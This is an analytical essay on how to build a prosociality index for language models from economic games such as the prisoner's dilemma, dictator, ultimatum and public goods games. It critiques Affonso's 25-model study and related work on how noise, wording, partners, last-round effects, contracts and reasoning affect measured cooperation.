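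#### Item response models

Item response models, which testing organisations use for exams, treat games as questions of different difficulty. A common version for a yes-or-no choice is:

chance of cooperating = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a* × (trait − *b*)))

The difficulty *b* is the trait level at which a model cooperates half the time, and *a* is how sharply the game separates models above that level from models below it. With *a* = 1, a model with a trait level of 0 would cooperate 73 per cent of the time in an easy game (*b* = −1) and 27 per cent of the time in a hard one (*b* = 1). A plain average would count cooperation in the two games equally.

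These statistical models can also compare language models that played different sets of games, as long as the sets share enough games, and they give a margin of error for the estimate of each language model's trait. The margin is wide for a language model that cooperates in every game, because no game was hard enough to show where it would stop cooperating.

In return, they need strong assumptions. A higher level of the trait must always make the prosocial answer more likely, which fails for ultimatum offers if the most prosocial offer is an even split. A game's difficulty must also be the same for every model. It might not be if one model treats the prisoner's dilemma as a textbook exercise and another treats it as a story about two people. Finally, once a model's level of the trait is known, one answer mustn't help to predict another. Players react to earlier rounds, so ten rounds against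 the same opponent can't count as ten separate questions.

### People across several games

The best-known evidence for a single trait comes from Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014). As McAuliffe and colleagues describe it, 576 people played the dictator game, the public goods game and both roles in the trust game once each, along with several games in which they could punish others. The cooperation games loaded on one factor and the punishment games on another. Peysakhovich and colleagues concluded that people have a general and stable inclination to give something up to benefit others, which they called the "cooperative phenotype". They didn't claim that the games measured only this inclination, since expectations about the other player also matter in some of them.

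Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög (2017), in *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*, added data from Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States, with more than 7,000 people in all. But most of the Norwegians played only the dictator game, so each correlation comes from a much smaller group:

| Country | Games | Correlation | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Dictator and public goods | 0.22 | 605 |
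| Norway | Public goods and prisoner's dilemma | 0.13 | 456 |
| Norway | Dictator and prisoner's dilemma | 0.05 | 915 |
| United States | Dictator and public goods | 0.31 | 582 |
| Austria | Dictator and public goods | 0.13 | 320 |
| Sweden | Dictator and public goods | 0.12 | 199 |

All the correlations are positive, but most are small. The three Norwegian correlations average 0.13. With that average correlation, a score combining six games would have a reliability of 0.48, and reaching 0.80 would take about 27 games.

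Some of the weakness is probably noise, because each person made only one decision per game. About four months after the first dictator game, 902 of the Norwegians played another one, this time with a punishment stage after it. The correlation between the two gifts was only 0.25, hardly more than the correlation between giving and contributing to the public good. Noise lowers correlations in a predictable way:

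observed correlation = underlying correlation × √(reliability of game 1 × reliability of game 2)

If two games each have a reliability of 0.5, an underlying correlation of 0.6 between them shows up as 0.3. In their experiment, McAuliffe and colleagues used repeated decisions to remove most of this measurement noise and estimated correlations of 0.47 to 0.56.

Reigstad and colleagues also found that people who gave nothing in either of the first two games cooperated at a rate of about 30 per cent four months later, compared with about 50 per cent for moderate givers. Their measure of individual stability is less convincing. It is 1 minus the gap between a person's average decisions at the two times, and 71 per cent of people scored above 0.67. Two unrelated numbers picked at random between 0 and 1 would score above 0.67 55 per cent of the time.

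Yamagishi, Mifune and colleagues (2013), in *Is behavioral pro-sociality game-specific?*, observed the same people in five games, including two prisoner's dilemmas, a trust game and a dictator game, and reported strong consistency across them. They left several months between games so that people would be less likely to repeat an earlier choice. This makes it less likely that the correlations between games come from playing them all in one sitting.

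People's average cooperation can be consistent across games even when their individual choices are not. *Cooperation in public goods games* (Mullett, McDonald and Brown, 2019) compared public goods games with two-option dilemmas that had matching incentives. Cooperation in one task predicted people's average cooperation in the other, but 28 per cent of responses were clear reversals of preference between the tasks. A trait index might rank these people fairly well and still be wrong about what they would do in a particular game.

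Results may also correlate across games because the games have a common setup, in which players share money they didn't earn with strangers under an experimenter's rules. McAuliffe and colleagues tested this by comparing their general factor with ratings of participants' altruism, trust and trustworthiness, made by the participants themselves and by people who knew them. Five of the six correlations were significant in the first session, though none was above 0.33. When 200 participants played again at least a week later, only one of the six was significant. Something beyond the common setup seems to affect how people first play the games, but the effect is modest and may fade with practice.

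#### Giving and punishing

Two experiments suggest that generosity and punishment are separate traits. In *Caring Cooperators and Powerful Punishers* (Chierchia, Parianen Lesemann et al., 2017), around 200 people played a large set of games, and the twelve resulting measures fell into two groups. Gifts, contributions, trust, trustworthiness, restraint in a common-pool game and offers in the ultimatum game loaded on one factor. Paying to punish others and rejecting unfair offers loaded on another, and the correlation between the two factors was below 0.04. *Cooperation across multiple game theoretical paradigms is increased by fear* (Chierchia, Parianen Lesemann et al., 2021) found the same two groups, with a correlation of −0.1.

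If language models followed this pattern, an index builder would have to score proposers and responders in the ultimatum game separately, because averaging the two roles would mix unrelated behaviours. In the 2017 experiment, offers loaded 0.50 on cooperation and 0.07 on punishment, while rejections loaded −0.05 on cooperation and 0.59 on punishment.

The two factors explained only 33 per cent of the variance in 2017 and 31 per cent in 2021, so about two-thirds of the differences between people were particular to single games or noise. The number of factors was also partly a judgement. In 2017, three statistical criteria favoured two factors and three other criteria favoured a third, which Chierchia and colleagues left out because it added little. They also dropped three games, including the stag hunt, which they excluded because it loaded on neither factor. Dropping it makes sense for a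 trait index, but a bundle of games meant to cover cooperation in general might well include it.

*Politeness and Compassion Differentially Predict Adherence to Fairness Norms* (Zhao, Ferguson and Smillie, 2017) did find a link between giving and punishing. In its experiment, 170 people could pay to punish a dictator who had been unfair to somebody else. Those who had given more as dictators themselves spent more on punishment, with a correlation of 0.32. In another group, the correlation between giving and paying to compensate the victim was 0.42. The punishers weren't the victims, so revenge is an unlikely motive, which might explain the link with generosity. But third-party punishment had almost no connection with the cooperation factor in the 2017 experiment by Chierchia and colleagues.

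In the Norwegian data, punishment correlated at only 0.04 to 0.05 with the standard dictator, public goods and prisoner's dilemma games. The samples were small (95 to 241 people) and punishing cost nothing, but on balance, punishment should probably have its own score.

We can't assume that any of these results hold for language models. A model might have learned from etiquette and advice columns to share money, and from economics textbooks to defect in a prisoner's dilemma. We would then have no reason to expect models that share more to cooperate more, even if people who share more do.

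### Affonso's 25 models

Among the multi-game comparisons in the earlier sections, Affonso's has one of the widest ranges, with 38 games and 25 models from seven developers. The models could see all earlier rounds of a game, and neutral letters such as J and F stood for the options, so a model couldn't simply choose the one labelled "cooperate". The results varied much more in some categories than in others:

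| Measure | Lowest model | Highest model | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination rate | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Strategic depth | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Competitiveness | 0.28 | 0.38 | not given |
| Trust | 0.03 | 0.66 | not given |
| Cooperation rate | 0.015 | 0.715 | about 0.5 |

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the average. Affonso doesn't give it for cooperation, but it can be calculated from his list of cooperation rates. He describes the range in cooperation as a 48-fold difference, but that ratio would halve if GPT-5 Nano cooperated 3 per cent of the time instead of 1.5. The gap of 70 percentage points between the highest and lowest rates is a safer summary.

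He concludes that models have converged on competitive rationality but differ in cooperation. The near-uniform coordination rates are weaker evidence than they look, because they measure only how often two players make matching choices. In the stag hunt, two players who both take the safe option match just as well as two who cooperate for the higher payoff. The category also includes matching pennies, in which one player wants to match and the other doesn't, so good players match only half the time. Models also barely differ on this measure, so most of the remaining variation may be noise and can't show much about a common trait.

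Grouping games under cooperation also needs justification. In the harsh version of the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 3 points if they cooperate, but a lone defector gets 7 and the cooperator gets nothing. Two players who took turns exploiting each other would average 3.5 points a round, more than they would get by always cooperating. In the commons dilemma, each player keeps what it harvests unless the total exceeds 70 units, so harvesting less than 70 in total helps nobody. In the El Farol bar game, where going out is worthwhile only if fewer than 60 per cent of players go, neither choice is obviously the cooperative one.

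#### Cooperation, trust and bargaining

If one trait affected all the games, models that cooperate more should also trust more and demand less. Affonso reports that trust follows a similar pattern to cooperation, but bargaining doesn't. In games where models demand a share of a fixed sum, average demands were between 32% and 51% of the total, regardless of the model's cooperation rate. He suggests that cooperation and aggressive bargaining are independent dimensions.

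He doesn't give a correlation, and the evidence doesn't fit the claim very well. The demands come from games in which models played each other, but the four models that cooperated about 70 per cent of the time never played other models. He also reports that Anthropic's models, which include those four, demanded only 32 to 41 per cent in one of the bargaining games, while OpenAI's newest models demanded more. That would suggest cooperative models ask for less. Bargaining may still be a separate trait, but these results don't show that it is.

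Correlations between individual games would help more. The supplement only gives each model's average cooperation rate across all ten cooperation games, so it doesn't show whether a model that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma also contributes to the public good. The raw data are public, so anyone can calculate these correlations. Within a model, the cooperation rate had an average standard deviation of 29 percentage points across trials, compared with 20 points between the models' averages. The game, the opponent and chance together therefore mattered more than which model was playing. In GAMA-Bench, thirteen older models' rankings on the two social dilemmas had a slight negative correlation.

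#### Two groups of models under different conditions

The 25 models took two versions of the test. Sixteen, mostly cheaper ones, played each other, copies of themselves and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, with five trials planned for each combination of game and opponent. The nine frontier models played only the fixed strategies, with one trial each. The frontier models' average cooperation rate was 55 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for the other sixteen.

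Some of this gap probably comes from the opponents. After the first round, Claude Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated on the previous move 72 per cent of the time, compared with only 50 per cent for opponents of the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5. Both models cooperated far more often after cooperation than after defection. If Opus had responded in the same way to opponents that cooperated as rarely as Haiku's did, it would have cooperated in about 49 per cent of those rounds, compared with Haiku's 37, and the gap would have shrunk from 32 points to 12. This correction is probably too large, because a strategy like tit-for-tat cooperates more with a cooperative model, so part of the difference between the opponents results from the models' own behaviour.

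The broad finding holds within each group, since cooperation ranged from 1.5 to 56.8 per cent among the sixteen models and from 23.0 to 71.5 per cent among the nine. But the 48-fold difference comes from comparing a model in one group with a model in the other, as does the 30-point gap between Anthropic's cheap and frontier models.

The number of trials also differs from the plan. Affonso planned about 57,860 trials but reports 51,906. He planned 54,560 for the sixteen models, but his counts for each model add up to 47,969, about 6,600 fewer. He planned about 3,300 for the nine, but those counts add up to 3,937, about 640 more. Less than 1 per cent of answers were unreadable, too few to account for the shortfall.

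The frontier models had between 56 and 90 cooperation trials each, although they were all supposed to face the same games and opponents. If some models missed the harder games or the less friendly opponents, the models' averages aren't fully comparable.

### Why 25 models are too few

McAuliffe and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that correlations become fairly stable in samples of more than 250. If two games have a correlation of 0.30 in a sample of 276 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.19 to 0.40. With 25 models, it is about −0.11 to 0.62, so the true correlation could be slightly negative or quite strong. Comparing 38 games also means testing 703 pairs. If no pair were related, about 35 would still pass the usual 5 per cent significance test by chance.

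Even those intervals assume that the 25 models are independent, but many come from the same developer. The four frontier models from Anthropic had cooperation rates between 69.0 and 71.5 per cent, so they are closer to one observation than to four. If each developer counted as one case, there would be only seven cases, and the interval around a correlation of 0.30 would run from about −0.59 to 0.86.

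The supplement has an example of how much one model can change the correlation in such a small sample. The correlation between the seven developers' averages for cooperation and trust is about 0.1. Meta has the lowest cooperation rate and the highest trust score, and its average comes from a single model, LLaMA 3.3 70B. Without that model, the correlation is about 0.8. An index builder could therefore conclude that cooperation and trust are unrelated or that they are nearly the same trait, depending on whether the model is included.

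Counting each developer once may overcorrect, though, because some developers' models differ a lot from one another. OpenAI's eight models cooperated at rates from 1.5 to 53.7 per cent. Affonso also compared the wording of the models' explanations, using a score that is positive if a model resembles others from the same developer more than it resembles other developers' models. The average was 0.48 for Anthropic and −0.60 for OpenAI.

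He calls the developer the dominant predictor of cooperation. In his data, the developer accounts for about 40 per cent of the variance in the models' cooperation rates, but sorting the models at random into seven groups of the same sizes would account for about 25 per cent on average. Anthropic's frontier models clearly cooperate at similar rates, but the similarity within developers is much less clear among the other models.

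A common factor can also appear without a common disposition when some of the models are related. Suppose one developer trains its models to contribute to public goods and, for unrelated reasons, to make generous offers. All its models will score high in both games, and scores in the two games will correlate across the sample. The factor would then reflect which behaviors developers tend to train together, and it could disappear when a developer changes its methods.

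Affonso ran a principal component analysis, a method described in the section on weights. The first two components explain 24.8 and 10.1 per cent of the variance, which he considers consistent with two dimensions, prosociality and strategic competence. But he analysed features such as how predictable a model's choices were and how they changed at the end of a game, not how prosocial they were. He describes the first component as the overall intensity of behaviour and the second as separating games by strategic structure, and neither is obviously prosociality.

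There were also far more features than models. Five features in each of 38 games would make 190 features, and there were only 25 models. With those numbers, even random data would produce a first component that explains about 7 per cent of the variance. The first component in the real data is well above that level, but the second isn't far above it.

Testing more models would help, especially models from more developers. A more direct test would be to change one model and see which of its scores move. If the games measure one trait, a change in that trait should shift the score on every game in proportion to the game's loading. Chierchia and colleagues did something similar with people, telling some participants that they were about to spend ten minutes with a group of puppies. Those participants' scores on the cooperation factor rose by about half a standard deviation compared with a control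 group, while their punishment scores didn't change significantly.

Researchers could train one copy of a language model to give more in the dictator game and then test it on the other games. If only its gifts changed, generosity in that game would be a separate habit. If its contributions and trust also rose, that would be better evidence for a common trait than a correlation across 25 related models. But the training could teach the model a general rule of being generous, so the result might be weak evidence about the original model.

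## Why a model does well in one game and badly in another

In GT-HarmBench, the set of high-stakes stories described in the first section, GPT-5.2 scored higher in the prisoner's dilemma than in the stag hunt, while Gemini 3 Flash did the opposite. GPT-5.2's result is stranger because a player always gives something up by cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, whereas in a stag hunt cooperating is the best reply to a partner who cooperates.

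A profile of separate scores shows when a model does well in one game and badly in another, which an average would hide, but it doesn't explain why. The cause could be a flaw in the test that needs fixing, such as too few trials or a badly worded rule. It could also be a real feature of the model, such as cooperating only while the other player can still retaliate. Researchers can usually tell these causes apart by changing one part of the test, because the causes predict different results.

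### Chance

A gap that comes from chance should shrink or change direction when somebody runs the same games again. If a model cooperates half the time, its measured rate after *n* independent yes-or-no trials has a 95 per cent margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*)

The margin of error on a model's cooperation rate is 13 percentage points with 56 trials and 4 points with 616, the smallest and largest numbers of cooperation trials for any model in Affonso's data. The margin for a difference between two games is wider, about 19 points with 56 trials in each.

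Rounds of a repeated game aren't independent trials, because players react to earlier rounds. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made 560 decisions in 56 games of ten rounds and cooperated in 35.7 per cent of them. If all 560 decisions were independent, the margin of error would be 4 points. Affonso instead calculates the interval from the 56 game averages, which gives a margin of 10 points.

The problem can be worse when one reply contains many games. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) collected 600 to 700 single-round trust games for each chatbot and persona in late 2023 and early 2024. Each request had the chatbot play 30 games against itself, so each set of results comes from only about 20 requests. If a chatbot tends to repeat the same amounts throughout a reply, the effective sample is closer to 20 than to 600.

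Scores for single games are often based on very few matches. The frontier models in Affonso's study seem to have played against 13 fixed strategies in each prisoner's dilemma but only three in each public goods game, facing each strategy once. A gap between the two games could come from three odd results or from the different opponents. With many pairs of games to compare, some gaps will also appear by chance. The safest check is to find a gap in one set of runs and see whether it reappears in another set with the same games, wording and opponents.

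### Wording and misread payoffs

If wording is the cause, scores should vary between versions of one game about as much as they do between games. In an extreme case, GPT-3.5's results on five phrasings of the diner's dilemma in GAMA-Bench ranged from 0 to 57. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) checks for this more systematically. It presents the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs under several framings, and past rounds in several formats, then tests each pair of versions for differences in cooperation and payoff. An index builder could run the same check on every game and take a gap between two games seriously only if it is clearly larger than the gaps between phrasings.

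Researchers can also multiply every payoff in a game by the same positive constant, which changes the units but not the incentives. Larger stakes might reasonably change how people play for real money, but a model receives nothing either way. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that this scaling changed behaviour in all five models it tested. Overall, play resembling constant defection became less common as the payoffs grew. So if the payoff is 3 points in one game and $300 in another, part of the difference between a model's scores in the two games may come from the units.

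In a public goods game, a different multiplier does change the incentives, and in a way that is easy to calculate. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, put three copies of a model in a group and let each contribute 10 points or nothing. They used three multipliers:

| Multiplier | Contributor's net loss | Gain to each of the other two |
|---|---|---|
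| 1.1 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| 2.0 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| 2.9 | 0.3 | 9.7 |

A model that weighs its own loss against the others' gain should contribute more often as the multiplier rises. A model that contributes equally often at 1.1 and 2.9 is probably following a habit and mostly ignoring the payoffs. A model that never contributes at any of the three multipliers could be selfish or could have misunderstood the game. Adding a fourth multiplier, 3.3, would help to distinguish these two explanations, because a contribution of 10 would then return 11 to the contributor, and even a selfish player should contribute.

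Researchers can also question the model directly about the rules. Before each chatbot played, Ou and colleagues tested whether it understood the rules, and they corrected wrong answers with worked examples. A typical question might be what a player earns by contributing when nobody else does. If a model can't answer, the index builder should record its score for that game as missing instead of low. A model that answers correctly may still ignore the payoffs when it chooses, so the tests with changed multipliers are still worth running.

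Tewolde and colleagues included a stag hunt as a check on their other results, and report that GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o regularly struggled to find and play the better equilibrium, where both players hunt the stag. They had told every model to maximise its own points, and both players earn more in that equilibrium, so a low score in this game looks more like poor strategic reasoning, or caution about the partner, than indifference to the partner's payoff.

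### Motive

The other player can reject an offer only in the ultimatum game, so comparing a model's offers there with its gifts in the dictator game is an easy way to see how much of its apparent generosity depends on the other player's power to refuse. A selfish player who fears rejection should give more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, while a player who wants an even split should give half in both.

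Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) compared how much ten models gave in the two games in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, with sums from 20 to 200,000 Indian rupees. They asked each model 150 times in each of 20 conditions (two games, five sums and two levels of starting wealth). Five models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1) offered a larger share in the ultimatum game. The other five (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Kimi K1.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) gave a larger share in the dictator game.

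DeepSeek-R1 is the clearest case in the first group. It almost always gave nothing as dictator. Its most common offer as proposer was one rupee, but it often offered more, and in its written reasoning it tries to work out how little it can offer without being rejected. An index that used only ultimatum offers would count those larger offers as generosity.

GPT-3.5 Turbo belongs in that group except at the largest sum, where it gave 15.9 per cent as dictator and offered 10.1 per cent as proposer in the ultimatum game. These two averages may not be comparable, because only 226 of its 300 ultimatum replies at that sum were usable, compared with 297 of its dictator replies.

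The second group is harder to explain. These models offered less in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, the opposite of what a strategic player would do. Polachek and colleagues interpret this as a failure to distinguish a game with possible retaliation from one without, but the models did treat the two games differently. The wording might be partly responsible. The ultimatum instructions came from a 2011 experiment with people in northeast India and were worded to encourage low offers, and the dictator version necessarily departs from them. Small changes in the prompt clearly affected offers elsewhere in the study. One extra sentence asking the model to act like a person raised ultimatum offers in seven of the ten models. Telling a model that it already had 493 rupees lowered offers in nine of them, although in some cases only slightly. I would want to see the dictator comparison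 repeated in several phrasings before concluding that half the models don't understand the ultimatum game.

Similar comparisons work for other games. A sender in the trust game may be generous or may be hoping for a return. If the second player can't send anything back, the game becomes a dictator game with tripled gifts, and hope of a return can't explain what the model sends. In the prisoner's dilemma, a model may defect to exploit its partner or because it expects the partner to defect. If the model moves second and sees that its partner has cooperated, only the first motive can explain a defection.

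A model can also cooperate for selfish reasons. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), nine models played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma after reading a score, from 0 to 100 per cent, for how similar the other player was to them. Without a score, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly every time. With one, six of the nine never cooperated at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent.

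Some models treated the score as the chance that the partner would make the same choice, and a short calculation shows why this can make cooperation pay. Call the score *s*, and take the payoffs from the first section: 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 if only one player defects. Suppose the partner defects whenever it doesn't copy the model's choice. Cooperating then earns 2*s* on average and defecting earns 1, so a selfish player should cooperate once *s* is above 50 per cent. If the partner instead does the opposite whenever it doesn't copy, defecting earns

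*s* + 3 × (1 − *s*) = 3 − 2*s*

and the threshold rises to 75 per cent. The models' explanations fit this account. They regularly mention the model's own payoff and seldom mention the total for both players.

This reasoning isn't universal among the models. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every similarity score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often, 70 per cent of the time, at a score of 80 per cent, and its rate fell back to zero as the score rose further. Kundu and colleagues took only ten replies for each decision, so the 70 per cent is a rough figure.

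### Partners

Many models respond strongly to what their partner did in the previous round, so their cooperation rate in a game depends on the partners they happen to meet there. Affonso measured how often each model cooperated after its opponent had cooperated and after it had defected. The table gives five models, along with their cooperation in the first round and the last two:

| Model | After cooperation | After defection | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
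|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.7% | 8.8% | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

The first four models would look very cooperative in a game full of cooperators and very uncooperative in a game full of defectors. GPT-5 Nano would look much the same in both. LLaMA 3.3 70B, which isn't in the table, cooperated slightly more after a defection (22.2 per cent) than after cooperation (14.3 per cent), so it would score higher in a game full of defectors.

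A researcher can test whether partners explain a gap between two games by having them play the same fixed strategies in both, then comparing how often the model cooperates after a partner cooperates and how often it does so after a partner defects. If each of these rates is the same in both games but the model's overall cooperation rates differ, the partners are the likely reason.

Affonso also sorts the models into types, which should be treated with some caution. He calls Gemini 3 Pro a "grudge-holder", because it cooperated after less than 3 per cent of defections, and Claude Opus 4.6 a "strict reciprocator". But Gemini forgave 5 of 181 defections and Claude 8 of 179, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4.1 meets his published criteria for a grudge-holder, but he labels it a strict reciprocator. The measure also can't detect a lasting grudge, because it uses only the previous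 round. A player who copies the opponent's last move and one who never forgives a defection will both defect immediately after it. They differ only once the opponent starts cooperating again.

### A known last round

The models in Affonso's games knew there would be ten rounds. A selfish player defects in the tenth because nobody can retaliate afterwards. If both players expect that, neither has anything to lose by defecting in round nine, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction. But in the studies Affonso cites, about 10 to 20 per cent of people still cooperate in the last round.

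Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than 54 per cent of its games in each of the first nine rounds, but in none in the tenth. It went from cooperating in 33 of 61 games in round nine to 0 of 61 in round ten, so chance can't explain the drop. Gemini 3.1 Pro's cooperation rate fell from 30.4 per cent to zero, and GPT-4.1's fell nearly as far.

That last round also affects the reciprocity rate in the table above. If Gemini 3 Pro's opponents cooperated in round nine about as often as they did overall (67 per cent), leaving out round ten raises the rate at which it cooperates after an opponent cooperates from 77.5 to about 87 per cent. Much of the apparent difference from Claude Opus 4.6 therefore comes from that round.

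Claude Opus 4.6 went from 55.6 per cent (40 of 72 games) in round nine to 56.9 per cent (41 of 72) in round ten. With so few games, the round-ten rate has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, but it is clearly far above zero. Affonso suggests that cooperation is a "terminal value" for this model and similar ones, meaning that they value it for itself and not only for the rewards it brings.

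The last round is a good place to test whether the model values cooperation for itself, because it has nothing further to gain by cooperating. But a model with that value would presumably also cooperate fairly often with partners who had just defected, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so only 4.5 per cent of the time. It might instead value something narrower, which is reciprocating cooperation.

The model could also have produced the same result by doing in round ten what it did in every other round. If a share *q* of its opponents cooperated in round nine, its usual responses would give a final rate of

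0.928 × *q* + 0.045 × (1 − *q*)

This comes to 56.9 per cent when *q* is about 59 per cent. The model's opponents cooperated 72 per cent of the time over rounds one to nine. Their rate was probably lower by round nine, because some of them copy the model's moves and the model was cooperating less by then. So 59 per cent is plausible, and the final rate needs no special explanation.

Affonso similarly cautions that his design can't rule out the possibility that these models aren't inclined to apply backward induction to cooperation. He points out that their explanations mention fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round. This fits his interpretation, but a model copying its partner's last move might write the same thing.

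A better test would be to ask the model, just before round ten, whether its opponent could still respond to a defection. If it answered correctly and still cooperated, the caveat would be much weaker. A single-round game would also help, because there is no earlier move to reciprocate. The evidence so far shows that Claude Opus 4.6 doesn't change its behaviour in the last round, but it doesn't show why.

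These rates pool Affonso's ten cooperation games, some of which don't clearly measure cooperation. Separate curves for each game would show whether the pattern comes mainly from the prisoner's dilemmas.

### Rules that make cooperation pay

Some games have rules that reward cooperation, so a selfish model can score well in them. Tewolde and colleagues added different rules to each of four social dilemmas and had six models play one another in every combination. They told each model to maximise its own total points.

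The prisoner's dilemma from the first section shows how the added rules work. Under a contract, the players can agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must give that player 2 points. A lone defector then ends up with 3 − 2 = 1 instead of 3, and a lone cooperator with 0 + 2 = 2 instead of 0. Each player now earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, so a selfish player would cooperate. Any transfer above 1 point is enough to make cooperating the better choice.

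A mediator is a third party that chooses for anyone who delegates to it. Suppose it cooperates if both players delegate, and defects if only one does. Two players who delegate get 2 each. A player who withdraws and defects gets only 1, because the mediator then defects for the other player.

Repetition encourages cooperation through the threat of retaliation. Tewolde and colleagues continued each game with a probability of 0.8 after every round, so there was no known last round and a game lasted five rounds on average. Against a partner who cooperates until the other player defects and then always defects, a player who always cooperates earns 2 × 5 = 10 points on average. A player who always defects earns 3 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average of 3 + 4 = 7.

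Another setup used reputation, where the partner changes every round but the model can see the new partner's record. The table gives the average payoff across all models and games, on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The second column gives the payoff after a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

| Added rule | Average payoff | After the simulation |
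|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with the past partners' records | 0.23 | not measured |
| Reputation, with the partner's own record only | 0.32 | not measured |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without an added rule, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly all the time. With contracts, the same models achieved 80 per cent of the possible gain. The reasons they gave were mostly about their own payoff and the equilibrium of the game. So a model that cooperates under a contract and defects without one may be consistently following its own interest. For a prosociality index, the games without contracts or mediators are more informative, because a selfish model has less reason to cooperate in them.

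Incentives don't fully explain these results. In theory, all of the rules except the simpler reputation system can support full cooperation in the same strict sense, yet their results differed widely in practice. Reputation also worked better when another round was less likely, which should have made cooperation less attractive. Models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record yet. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that models may not handle long histories well, in which case part of the low score for reputation comes from trouble reading the prompt.

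The instruction to maximise points may also matter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in the first round of every game in Affonso's study, where the published example prompt contains no such instruction. It almost always defected in the single-round games of Tewolde and colleagues, where it was told to maximise its points. Either the instruction or the prospect of later rounds could explain the difference. A single-round game without the instruction would show which matters more. Until someone runs one, the near-total defection is good evidence of how these models behave when told to pursue their own score, but weaker evidence of how they behave by default.

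### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning models are trained to write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Tewolde and colleagues cite two 2025 papers as evidence that this training makes models less cooperative: *Corrupted by Reasoning*, by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, and *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, by Li and Shirado. *Corrupted by Reasoning* found that reasoning models free-ride in public goods games. One explanation would be that the extra reasoning leads a model to notice that it earns more by defecting. If so, switching the reasoning off should restore cooperation.

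Later results don't fit that very well. Tewolde and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash defected in single-round dilemmas both with and without reasoning, and that Qwen3 30B, which isn't a reasoning model, defected too. They speculate that developers now train nearly all models on reasoning written by earlier reasoning models, which spreads the habit of defecting to models that don't write out any reasoning.

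Affonso's data include three more comparisons, all from repeated games. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8 per cent of the time without its thinking mode and 39.3 per cent with it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 28.5 and 26.5 per cent. Both differences are small enough that chance could explain them. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, cooperated more than DeepSeek V3 (36.6 against 31.0 per cent), but the two were trained separately, so the difference may have nothing to do with reasoning. The versions without a thinking mode could also write some reasoning in their visible answers, so these comparisons don't fully isolate the effect of reasoning.

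A better hypothesis may be that reasoning makes models follow a game's incentives more closely, whether or not those incentives favor cooperation. Kundu and colleagues found that with more reasoning effort, models' responses to similarity scores came closer to a formal model of self-interested play. If the hypothesis is right, reasoning should lower cooperation in a single-round dilemma and raise it under a contract. Researchers could test this by running one model at several levels of reasoning effort in both games. If cooperation fell in both, that would support the older explanation.

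### Recognising the game or the test

The prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks, so a model may recall what players are supposed to do instead of working out the payoffs. If so, its behaviour should change a lot when the game's name or labels change but the payoffs stay the same.

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) has the most direct evidence, from tests on four models that changed one feature of the prompt at a time. When the options were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", the larger models cooperated at or near 100 per cent, whatever the framing or the payoffs. When the options were renamed "Circle" and "Square", all four models chose a mixture of the two. But neutral wording raised cooperation in another comparison, where one model went from 2 per cent in the named game to 100 per cent when the same payoffs appeared as a neutral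 task. The model was set to always pick the most likely next word in that comparison, so a slight preference could show up as 100 per cent.

Familiar words can therefore push a score up or down, which could create a gap between two games if one prompt says "cooperate" and another says "option A". Affonso avoids this problem by using neutral letters, but his standard prisoner's dilemma has the textbook payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which a model could still recognise. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) similarly avoids mentioning the game's name or prisons. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that their models did best in the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is common in training text.

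A stronger test changes the payoffs so that the familiar answer is wrong. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* describes three steps, which first change the story but keep the payoffs, then change the numbers, and then reverse the incentives. In its reversed prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is the better choice whatever the partner does. In its reversed ultimatum game, a responder who rejects an offer gets 40 points, so rejecting is better only if the offer is below 40. A model counts as following the payoffs if at least 70 per cent of its decisions fit the new incentives, and as following a familiar script if 30 per cent or fewer do.

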